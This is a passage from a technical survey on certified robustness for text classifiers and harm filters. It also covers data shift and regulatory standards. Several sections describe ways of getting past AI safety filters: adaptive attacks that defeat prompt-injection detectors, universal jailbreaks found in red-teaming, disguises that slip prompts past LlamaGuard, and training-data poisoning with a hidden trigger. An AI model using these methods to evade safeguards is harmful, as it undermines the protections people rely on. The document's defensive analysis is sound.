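Using balls around individual word embeddings can reduce the mismatch between the certified region and the sentences it should contain, if someone checks which words fall inside each ball. Chen and colleagues did this for their gender and toxicity classifiers by comparing each certified radius with the distances to related terms.

A person still needs to review the choice of related terms. For gender, Chen and colleagues took the 50 tokens nearest to "male" and "female" in the space they had trained, so the training partly determined which terms the certificate had to cover. The published neighbours of some insults include word fragments left by the tokeniser, such as "ore" and "tt". A reviewer who reads the list can question such entries.

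### Boxes in the last layer of a harm filter

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, moved the region to the far end of the network. They trained three filters for harmful prompts, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Each filter ends with a classification head, which takes the final vector $x$ of one summary token and computes the score

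$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The filter flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

To define harm, they ran 10,000 toxic examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, through each filter and drew a rotated box around the final vectors. If entry $i$ of the vector lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest value before the squeeze is

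$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

Since $\sigma$ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box is $\sigma(z_{\min})$. This is ordinary interval arithmetic, and it is exact here because the head has only one affine step. With $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$, the first entry in [1, 3] and the second in [0, 1.5], the minimum is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and the lowest score is 0.62. The whole box passes at BERT's threshold of 0.48 but not at Llama's threshold of 0.80.

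Kezins and colleagues tried a single box for each filter and then several smaller boxes around clusters of examples, each with two thresholds. Every configuration contained a point that scored too low. They conclude that all three filters have provable safety holes. They report only one result for each configuration with several boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed.

### What the counterexamples show

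No verifier could have certified the single boxes, because each was drawn around all 10,000 examples and some of those scored far below the thresholds. The minimum scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. Kezins and colleagues present these low scores as confirmation that the holes are real. The scores do show that the filters miss known toxic text, but running the filters on the examples is enough to show this, and the proof identifies no new hole that anyone can inspect.

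Kezins and colleagues chose a threshold meant to be cautious, but each filter still missed some of the 10,000 examples. They had set the threshold at the lowest score among 100 toxic test examples, so each filter caught all 100. A perfect result on 100 examples is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

Nobody can turn the other low-scoring points back into text. They may lie in parts of the box that no prompt maps to, just as an interval box around a word contains vectors that match no word. A developer therefore can't use a failed check to work out which prompts to add to the training data.

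The boxes also represented harmful text poorly. Kezins and colleagues built each box from 9,900 toxic examples, then checked it on 100 new toxic examples and 100 harmless ones. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the new toxic examples. The one for GPT-2 contained 83%, but it also contained many of the harmless examples. A filter that correctly let those harmless texts through would fail the check, so for GPT-2, failing it doesn't show that the filter is faulty.

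Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low figure to the way it spreads harmful content over a wide region, although they also mention the number of dimensions. A simple calculation suggests that the dimensions explain much of it. In any one direction, the chance that a new example falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones is 2 in 9,901. Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries, and if the directions were independent, a new example would fall inside the box with probability

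$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{9901}\right)^{4096} \approx 0.44$$

even if it came from exactly the same source. For 768 entries, as in the small GPT-2, the figure is 0.86, close to the 83% observed.

Splitting the examples into clusters didn't help much. Llama's smaller boxes contained at most 28% of the new toxic examples, and they included more harmless ones.

### A probability in place of a box

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic examples and calculated how much of each distribution the head would flag. At the ordinary thresholds, it would flag 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On the 100 toxic test examples, the filters had caught 85%, 100% and 86% respectively, so the method ranks Llama below GPT-2 even though the Llama filter caught more.

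These percentages describe the fitted curves, so they are only as accurate as the fit. They don't carry the kind of confidence guarantee that randomized smoothing provides. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples exceed the threshold would estimate the same quantity without assuming a shape for the curve, and a standard confidence interval would apply if the examples were a random sample.

Neither the boxes nor the curves cover the transformer that produces the final vector. If a box had passed verification, every prompt whose vector fell inside it would be flagged, but nobody could know which prompts those were without running the filter on each one, and that would give the score directly, without the box. The boxes around sentence vectors have the same problem, because the unverified transformer also determines which sentences fall inside them.

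### What a reviewer can check

A synonym list is the only one of these specifications that a reviewer can read in full. A 20-word message with eight substitutes for each word has about $10^{19}$ rewrites, but the reviewer only has to read 160 substitutes.

| Question for the reviewer | Synonym list | Box around sentence vectors | Box in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which texts are covered? | Every combination of the listed words | Known only for sentences someone has tried | Known only for texts someone has tried |
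| Which part of the classifier does the proof cover? | All of it, from word embeddings to label | The small network after the transformer | The final affine step and threshold |
| What does a counterexample look like? | A sentence, if a search of the list finds one | A vector, usually without a sentence | A vector, usually without a text |

Reading the substitutes one by one can miss how they change a message's meaning in combination. A clinic could also draw complete rewrites at random and ask nurses whether each message still needs the same response. If the nurses said yes for all 300 rewrites in a random sample, the clinic could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the set was faulty. In a set of $10^{19}$ rewrites, nearly $10^{17}$ could still be faulty, so a reviewer should separately check substitutes that affect severity, timing or negation.

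A reviewer can test the boxes by computing the vectors of new sentences and counting how many land inside. This test is useful if the sentences come from people who had no part in building the boxes, but it gives only an average over the sentences tried. The boxes could still contain a sentence of the wrong kind that nobody thought to include in the test.

A box around sentence vectors has one advantage over a list of single-word substitutes. It can contain two messages that differ in word order and length, as two patients' descriptions of the same complaint usually do. A clinic could collect pairs of real messages about the same complaint and count how often the second falls within the perturbation set of the first. None of these studies reports such a count, and it wouldn't account for rewrites that an attacker chose to fall outside the set.

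## What attacks and changed data show about the limits of certificates

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses inputs to defeat it. A sound certificate holds against this attacker within the perturbation set, because the proof covers every input in the set, however it was chosen. Even with the weights, the synonym list and unlimited computing time, the attacker can't find an allowed rewrite that changes the label. Smoothing certificates are slightly weaker, because each has a small chance of being false and an attacker can try many messages.

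A filter that stops every known attack in testing may fail against the next one. A certificate covers every attack within its perturbation set, but an attacker can get round it by writing something outside that set or by starting from a text that the verifier can't certify. Even without an attacker, the messages a classifier receives may begin to differ from those its developers tested it on.

### Text filters under adaptive attack

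Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences for large language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Four of the defences were filters that look for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the material a model reads. An automated attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, Google's Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard, and in 71% against PIGuard. In Meta's own benchmark, one PromptGuard model had caught 97.5% of attacks. The automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see, but people in a red-teaming competition also got hundreds of injections past the filters. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful,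 so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many more harmless texts.

Some newer filters have done better in their developers' tests. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports stable results under several adaptive attacks, one of which got past Prompt Guard 93% of the time. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), rewriting prompts with synonyms helped them evade one component of the filter, but the whole filter caught more of the rewritten prompts than of the originals. These results deserve some caution because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' tests.

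Anthropic's filters have had much more testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted how often paid red-teamers found a serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions. The red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to an older version and 2 in 226,000 queries to a redesigned one. With so few successes, the lower rate could be due to chance.

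A third version had 5 in 569,000 queries, and none of those attacks got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the final version, again no attack got answers that detailed to all eight questions.

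Robustness also varies widely between companies. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on each of four leading language models. Across all its testing, it found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, but the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

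Adaptive attackers don't always succeed with reasonable effort, and good engineering can make attacks much harder without any proof of robustness. A certificate for synonym swaps would have ruled out only a small part of what these attackers tried, because none of them had to keep to a list of synonyms.

### Rewrites outside the set

A typical word-substitution set leaves out most of the ways a person can reword a message. *CERT-ED* (2024) notes that word-substitution attacks don't represent everything an adversary can do, since they never insert or delete words. It treats paraphrasing whole sentences as a separate kind of attack. A set built from English synonyms also leaves out translations into Spanish.

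Small character changes can also fall outside the set. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, describe a test where extra punctuation and spacing lowered the toxicity scores from Google's Perspective service. They add that a spell-checker easily detects many such changes. A deployer can therefore bring some of these texts back inside the set by cleaning them before classification, but this doesn't help with paraphrases.

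*Text-CRS* (2023) tested certified classifiers on changes outside the sets their certificates cover. SAFER and CISS, the two smoothing methods described earlier, certify only synonym swaps. The test used news texts, product reviews and film reviews that an attack had rewritten so that an ordinary classifier mislabelled them. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The first row counts only texts that were both correctly labelled and certified. The other rows count all correctly labelled texts, because neither method can certify the rewrites in those rows.

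| Rewrite | SAFER | CISS |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms swapped (certified) | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| Words reordered | 80.0 | 65.5 |
| Synonyms inserted | 71.8 | 58.0 |
| Other words inserted | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| Words deleted | 66.8 | 54.3 |

SAFER's accuracy on attacks outside the set of synonym swaps it certifies was up to 20 points below its certified accuracy of 86.5%. The true drop is probably larger, because certified accuracy is a lower bound and SAFER's actual accuracy on the certified swaps may be higher. The attacks were also designed to fool an ordinary classifier, whereas an adaptive attacker would search for rewrites that fool SAFER itself.

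Some of the errors may come from the rewrites rather than the classifier. *Text-CRS* used ChatGPT to compare the rewrites with the originals, and ChatGPT rated only 73% of them as similar in meaning. The correct label may have changed for some of the rest.

The CISS averages hide a large difference between datasets. On rewritten film reviews outside its set, CISS was right only 25% to 33% of the time, although more than 82% of unaltered film reviews were certified in the same study. Accuracy can fall below chance here because every test text had already fooled an ordinary BERT classifier, and CISS is also built on BERT.

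Language-model filters can fail in the same way. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) disguised each of 100 unsafe prompts in three ways that went far beyond swapping words but weren't adapted to the filter being tested. LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, stopped 50% of the prompts with the first disguise, 20% with the second and 12% with the third.

One response is to certify a larger set of edits. *Text-CRS* offers certificates for reordering, insertion and deletion by combining random shuffling with noise in the embeddings. But Huang and colleagues, who developed AdaptDel, write that certificates of this design typically fail to cover even a single word edit. One difficulty is that the shuffling part of the certificate limits the total number of places that words can move. Inserting one word at the front of a 215-word review moves every later word by one place, for a total of 215.

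AdaptDel covers insertions and deletions directly, but only a few of them. A full paraphrase usually changes more words, and a certificate that allowed more changes would be more likely to cover texts that should have a different label.

### Choosing what was never certified

Even if a verifier certifies 75% of test messages, an attacker may succeed more than 25% of the time. The percentage describes messages drawn at random, and an attacker can draft several messages and send the one that works.

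The film-review network of Jia and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an attacked accuracy of 75.0%. Because these figures are so close, the share of reviews that fail after allowed word swaps is known to be about 25%. Roughly 19% fail without any swaps, since the network's accuracy on unaltered reviews is 81%. If an attacker drafts $k$ reviews that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets the wrong label is $1 - 0.75^k$ with word swaps and $1 - 0.81^k$ without them.

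| Drafts | At least one fails as written | At least one fails with word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 25% |
| 5 | 65% | 76% |
| 10 | 88% | 94% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.7% |

An attacker who keeps rewording one idea may need more attempts, because similar drafts tend to succeed or fail together, while one who knows the classifier's weak points may need fewer. An attacker with the weights can also run the verifier and discard every draft it certifies.

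For networks with looser bounds, certified accuracy doesn't show how many of the uncertified texts an attacker could exploit.

The average over a test set is the right measure when the attacker can't choose the starting text. For example, someone who intercepts a random patient's message and can only swap listed synonyms can't change the label if the message is certified. An attacker facing a prompt filter writes the whole prompt, so the average is a poor guide to their chance of success. A certificate for one prompt's neighbourhood can't establish whether any harmful prompt gets through, which is what matters for the filter.

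Publishing certificates can also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this for image classifiers certified by smoothing or by intervals. A certified radius rules out successful attacks within that distance of an image, so an attacker who knows the radius can search elsewhere. Their method produced a smaller damaging change than comparable attacks 74% more often, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They recommend keeping certificates and vote shares confidential. The certificates remain true even if an attacker has read them.

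### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Unlike a certificate for a single text, certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so it carries the uncertainty of any sample. If a verifier certifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn texts, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 742 of 1,000 reviews are certified, the estimated certified rate is 74.2% plus or minus 2.7 points (71.5% to 76.9%). Testing 100,000 reviews would reduce the margin to about 0.3 points.

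The interval applies only to reviews drawn from the same source as the sample. It doesn't cover reviews of a different kind of product or reviews written ten years later, and a larger sample from the old source wouldn't change that.

A change in the mix of messages can alone change certified accuracy. Suppose a verifier certifies 95% of harmless patient messages with the correct label but only 50% of hazardous ones. If 8.2% of messages are hazardous, as in the Medicaid study, certified accuracy is 91.3%. If an outbreak raises the hazardous share to 30%, certified accuracy falls to 81.5%, although the classifier hasn't changed and every certificate is still correct.

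The link between inputs and labels can also change. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, trained a classifier to sort handwritten digits into two groups, one printed in green and the other in red. The classifier separated the groups perfectly until the researchers swapped the colours, then failed because it had learned to rely on colour rather than shape. Similarly, if one clinic's urgent messages usually mention a particular programme, a text classifier might rely on the programme's name and fail at a clinic that uses the name differently.

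### Bounds for a limited shift

If the change in the data is limited in size, it is possible to prove a lower limit on accuracy after the change. Weber and colleagues measure the change by the Hellinger distance. Write $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the probabilities of labelled text $i$ before and after the shift. The distance is

$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the old and new data have nothing in common.

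The bound has a simple geometric form. The square roots $\sqrt{p_i}$ make up a vector of length 1, and so do the $\sqrt{q_i}$. The angle $\varphi$ between the two vectors satisfies $\cos\varphi = 1 - H^2$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ before the shift is the squared length of the part of the first vector that belongs to misclassified texts, so it can be written as $\sin^2\theta$ for some angle $\theta$. The shift can turn the vector by at most $\varphi$ towards the misclassified texts. The new error rate $\varepsilon'$ is therefore at most

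$$\varepsilon' \le \sin^2(\theta + \varphi)$$

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. This is equivalent to the longer formula that Weber and colleagues give.

The argument works for any yes-or-no outcome, so a deployer can count every text that isn't both correctly labelled and certified as an error. For the film-review network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.258 and $\theta$ is about 30.5 degrees. A distance of 0.10 adds 8.1 degrees, which raises the upper limit on the error to 0.39 and so guarantees a certified accuracy of at least about 61%. Starting from the lower end of the confidence interval, 71.5%, reduces this guarantee to about 58%.

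A distance of 0.10 can correspond to different kinds of change in the data. It could be a shift from equal numbers of positive and negative reviews to a 64%/36% split, a rise in the share of hazards among the Medicaid messages from 8.2% to about 17.5%, or 2% of texts being of a kind that never occurred before.

The guarantee is cautious in all these cases because it allows for every shift of the same size. If only the mix of positive and negative reviews changed, to 64% and 36%, certified accuracy could fall no lower than 67%. If 2% of the reviews were entirely new and the classifier failed on all of them, certified accuracy would still be 72.7%.

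Weber and colleagues tested their bounds on BERT with 2,000 Yelp reviews. They also randomly changed the mix of classes 100,000 times for Yelp and a set of small images. The actual error always stayed within the bounds, but there was a clear gap between the error and the bounds.

Using this guarantee requires knowing how far the data have shifted. Estimating the Hellinger distance from real data is difficult, and Weber and colleagues call it largely an open problem. Without an estimate, a clinic can show that certified accuracy stays above 61% if the distance is at most 0.10, but the bound provides no evidence that the distance is that small.

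Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, instead limit the average amount by which inputs change. Some inputs may change a lot and others not at all. Their method randomly alters each input before classification, and the labels must remain correct after the shift. If $\epsilon$ is the average change, their theorem limits the difference between the old accuracy $A$ and the new accuracy $A'$:

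$$|A - A'| \le \psi(\epsilon)$$

The function $\psi$ limits how much the random alteration can differ between two inputs at a given distance.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on images, but the earlier masking example shows how it could work for text. If a system keeps 4 of 20 words at random, the masked copies of two messages that differ in one word will differ with probability at most 0.2. So if messages of this length change by one word on average, accuracy on a single randomly masked copy of each message, without a vote, can fall by at most 20 percentage points.

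The two kinds of bound suit different situations. The Hellinger distance is 1, its maximum, if every message in the new data differs from all the old ones by even one word. The average change stays small in that case, but the bound based on it doesn't cover a clinic that starts to receive twice as many hazardous messages, because the theorem doesn't allow labels to change.

### Certifying each message as it arrives

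A deployer can avoid relying on an average by running the verifier on every incoming message. The system uses the label if the proof succeeds and sends the message to a person to read if it fails. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call this online certification, as opposed to offline certification on test data before deployment.

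Online certification largely solves the problem that data shift poses for the stability of individual decisions, because each certificate is computed for the current message and doesn't depend on whether that message resembles earlier ones. If the data change so much that the classifier becomes fragile, more proofs fail and more messages go to a person.

A certificate shows that the label would be the same for every text in a set around the message that arrived. Lorenz and colleagues write that it can guarantee that nobody manipulated the input, but it protects against an earlier manipulation only if the original text lies in that set. If the manipulation stayed within a limit on insertions, deletions and replacements together, the original is within the same limit of the altered text. Huang and colleagues note that this isn't true of a limit on deletions alone.

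Lists of nearest neighbours can fail in the same way. "Acute" may be among the eight nearest neighbours of "severe" even though "severe" isn't among the eight nearest neighbours of "acute". If an attacker changes "severe" to "acute", a certificate for the received message doesn't cover the original. The deployer can fix this by adding the missing reverse links, but the larger perturbation set is harder to certify.

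Referral doesn't catch decisions that are stable but wrong. The film-review network mislabels about 190 of 1,000 reviews in their original wording. Suppose 100 of those wrong labels are stable under every allowed word swap. At run time the verifier would certify them along with the 742 correct ones, so about 12% of the labels accepted without referral would be wrong. This error rate can't be worked out from the published certified accuracy, which counts certified mistakes and uncertified labels together as failures. A clinic would have to measure it separately, on labelled data that still represent the messages it receives.

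Attackers can aim for such mistakes. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) produced altered images that certified classifiers mislabelled and gave strong certificates. The certificates were valid, since small further changes didn't alter the wrong labels. The altered images lay outside the certified regions of the originals. A text attacker could do the same with a paraphrase, and the system would then accept the wrong label without sending the message to a person.

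The opposite problem is a flood of messages that the verifier can't certify. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day and the verifier certifies 750, leaving 250 for nurses to read. If someone sends another 500 messages that can't be certified, the nurses' workload triples. The clinic must then either make patients wait longer or start trusting uncertified labels.

Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare such a flood during training. When they added 1% of manipulated examples to the training data, a hidden trigger in the input lowered the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. The model looked normal in evaluation, and the defences they tried had little or no effect. Even without an attacker, the nurses could be overloaded if patients began to write in a style that the verifier handles poorly.

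The deployer can reduce the load by certifying only the "routine" labels, because nurses already read the messages that the sorter labels urgent. The deployer can also send uncertified messages to a slower, more accurate classifier before involving a person. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar arrangement without certificates. In one version of their system, a first classifier that needs little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a second one. Their final system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. An uncertified share of 25% would be 500 times as large, far too much for people to review in a service with millions of users.

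Deployers can also use the share of certified messages as a warning sign, because they can measure it without knowing the correct labels. If it falls from 74% to 65% over 1,000 messages, sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop, and the deployer should look for a change in the data or an attack. However, the share can stay steady while more of the certified predictions become wrong, so the clinic would still need staff to check a random sample of the certified messages.

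## What standards and regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act and the standards and guides discussed below call for robustness, and several of them describe formal proof as one way to show it, but none requires a robustness certificate for a text classifier. The AI Act binds companies that sell or run high-risk systems in the EU. Standards are voluntary, although following certain European ones brings a legal advantage. Guides from supervisors and universities are only advice.

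### The binding text

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

Reworded text can fall under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the system, so it would cover a patient's typos. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's output. It requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", so it would cover an attacker's synonym swaps. A certificate can serve as evidence under both paragraphs, because it holds whether a rewrite was accidental or deliberate. But the article doesn't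 specify a method of proof or which rewrites a system has to withstand.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One possible difficulty involves certified training. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, which, read literally, might oblige a provider to use certified training wherever it works. But certified training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered text, and the same article requires appropriate accuracy. It doesn't specify how to weigh resilience against accuracy.

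These duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, which include many medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, sets these dates. A classifier that sorts patient messages could fall into either group, depending on its intended purpose. A prompt filter in front of a chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, though it may be part of a system that is.

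### The European standards are late

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider may show compliance in another way, but without that presumption.

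In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asks for separate specifications on robustness (paragraph 4) and cybersecurity (paragraph 5). A certificate of robustness to word swaps could therefore count as evidence under two standards with different criteria. Where applicable, the standards must include verification and testing methods, and criteria that an outsider can check objectively.

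The request also makes it unlikely that the standards will require formal proof. They must reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as what is accepted as good practice in technology. This need not include research "still in an experimental stage". Deterministic verifiers can't yet usefully certify large pre-trained transformers, so a drafting committee could reasonably treat these verifiers as experimental.

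CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver everything by 31 August 2025, but they missed that date and adopted an exceptional procedure. A draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can now skip the final vote, and the comments on it are held for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The table shows the status of the most relevant projects. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
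|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness by title, transparency by its abstract | Draft |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural networks | Last recorded step in January 2023 |

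Only the quality-management standard is finished, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and it covers how a company organises its work. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* says the cybersecurity draft gives objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution achieves its aim. Those criteria could determine whether a robustness certificate counts as evidence of protection against adversarial examples.

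The robustness standard is harder to find. DIN, the German standards body, has an entry for Part 2, *AI trustworthiness framework*, that still has "accuracy and robustness" in the title but describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as "Transparency". DIN also lists a new Part 4, in a separate entry, that covers accuracy alone. The committee has probably split up the old Part 2 and moved robustness elsewhere in the series. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk duties begin.

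The last row of the table covers an international standard that Europe might adopt unchanged. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* records no progress towards adoption since 2023. The Commission allows harmonised standards to build on international ones only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the international standard that deals most directly with certificates. Its purpose is to help developers choose and apply formal methods. According to its introduction, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

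The standard sets out three steps. The developer builds a mathematical model of all the system's possible behaviours, then states a requirement in mathematical terms. Finally, a formal method checks the requirement and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The standard names four properties that a developer might want to prove:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes.
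- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes.
- Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output.
- Reachability concerns whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment.

A robustness certificate proves stability. ISO/IEC recommend a stability criterion for any decision that a neural network handles, such as classification. The criterion has to hold throughout a stated domain, so passing every test in a validation set isn't enough. A developer can ask whether the output's variation stays under a threshold or how large the stable domain is. For a text classifier, answering the second question means finding a certified radius.

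The standard uses "shall" for what a developer must do to claim conformity, not for a legal duty. For example, a stability criterion shall state the inputs and outputs it covers and the expected property. Anyone who uses such criteria to compare networks shall also use the same task, domain and objective. A comparison of the published IMDB figures for SAFER and CISS would not meet this requirement, because the figures are based on different synonym lists.

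The standard covers text. It defines transformers, mentions natural language processing as an application, and gives the words in a sentence as an example of a non-numerical attribute. According to the standard, there are infinitely many valid English sentences, but a developer can still describe a domain by a limit such as maximum sentence length. The attributes should also let the developer generate a new input from an existing one, which is easy with a synonym list but not with a box around sentence vectors.

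ISO/IEC state that formal methods apply to all types of neural network, despite problems of scale. For text this is true only in a weak sense, because the certified radii of deep transformers are so small. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that local properties, which concern inputs near one sample, are easier to specify than global ones but give no guarantee for other samples. This limit applies to every certificate for a single text.

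A draft Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and presents them as a complement to formal ones. The draft, which may still change, would require developers to justify their thresholds in writing, test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones, and keep testing on fresh data after deployment. It also covers inputs from outside the intended domain, such as Austrian German in a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany. These tests address changes in the data, which certificates do not cover.

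### A text classifier in Spanish guidance

A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the most detailed official treatment of a text classifier. The guide isn't legally binding and is meant to help companies until the harmonised standards are available. It adopts ISO/IEC's four properties and adds reliability.

One of its worked examples is a system that detects false reports. The worst error would be to label a genuine complaint as false, because nobody would deal with it properly. To check that single words can't change the decision, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports. It then generates variants of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a general list of Spanish words, and studies how the classifier responds.

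Such testing cannot prove robustness because there are too many variants to check. Changing 5% of a 200-word complaint means replacing 10 words. If the replacements come from a list of 1,000 words, there are about $2 \times 10^{46}$ possible variants. If the provider tried 1,000 random variants and none changed the label, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all variants do. That would be reassuring about accidental changes, but not about deliberate attacks.

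The masking certificates described earlier could in principle replace the sample with a guarantee. If the system votes over copies that keep 10 of the 200 words, changing any 10 words can shift the vote share by at most

$$1 - \binom{190}{10} \Big/ \binom{200}{10} \approx 0.41$$

so the label is safe if its share is above 0.91. The difficulty is that ten words may be too few to tell a false report from a genuine one.

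AESIA then adds what it calls an "incomplete formal" method. The provider counts how often certain words occur in a control group of complaints and constructs a function that classifies each of those complaints correctly. It then compares the classifier's predictions with the function's on the control group and on other complaints. This shows how often the two programs agree on the complaints tried, but it doesn't prove anything about a perturbation set. Under ISO/IEC's three steps, a formal method would have to check a mathematical requirement against a model of the classifier. An assessor who finds the words "formal method" in a compliance file should therefore ask for the exact statement and the inputs it covers.

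In the guide's other example, the provider of a system that ranks employees for promotion finds no suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical methods instead, which the guide treats as acceptable. Elsewhere the guide recommends identical validation and production environments, partly because changes in numerical precision can affect robustness, and a proof about an idealised network needs the same safeguard.

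### Aviation

Formal methods have come closest to regulatory use in aviation, where companies must already show regulators how they meet each certification objective. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, an April 2023 report by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, investigates formal methods for machine learning systems, especially neural networks. According to an EASA announcement, the report addresses the agency's objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model.

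One goal of the ForMuLA project was to propose formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for key certification objectives, according to slides by Collins Aerospace (2023). The word "anticipated" matters because the objectives come from a concept paper, not a binding rule. MLEAP, a later EASA research project, cited ForMuLA's results as showing that formal methods are an efficient way to meet such objectives. EASA says MLEAP's findings feed into a rulemaking task on AI.

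ForMuLA's example was a system that estimates how much longer equipment will last. MLEAP studied drone collision avoidance, visual inspection for maintenance, and speech-to-text for air traffic control. Speech-to-text deals with language, but it produces a transcript rather than a class label.

Aviation's experience may not transfer easily to text. ISO/IEC cite air traffic collision avoidance as a case where the inputs have a clear meaning, so engineers can specify the range of valid values and aim for a guarantee over all of them. Engineers can also say how far a sensor reading might plausibly drift, but there is no comparable physical tolerance for synonyms. The Collins slides also use "robustness" to mean how a system behaves near the limits of its design conditions, which is broader than keeping the same label when words are swapped.

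### What AMLAS expects of verification evidence

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a voluntary method for building the safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover assurance scope, safety requirements, data, training, model verification and deployment. The method supplies argument patterns, which are templates of claims that a developer fills in with evidence.

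A developer first derives the component's safety requirements from the needs of the whole system, and verification must then produce evidence on each one. A certificate for a convenient perturbation set is therefore of little use if no safety requirement refers to that set. Before certifying the patient-message sorter, someone would have to establish which rewordings occur and which mistakes could harm a patient.

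The University of York's guidance *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* describes testing and formal verification as separate activities. Testers have to show that their tests exercised the model and covered its input domain sufficiently. Formal verification provides "irrefutable evidence" that the model satisfies properties derived from its requirements, but only for those properties as written.

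The guidance adds that when a property is false, formal verification typically gives a counterexample that developers can use to improve the data or the training. But most verifiers that can handle transformers are incomplete, so developers would need to search for counterexamples with a separate attack.

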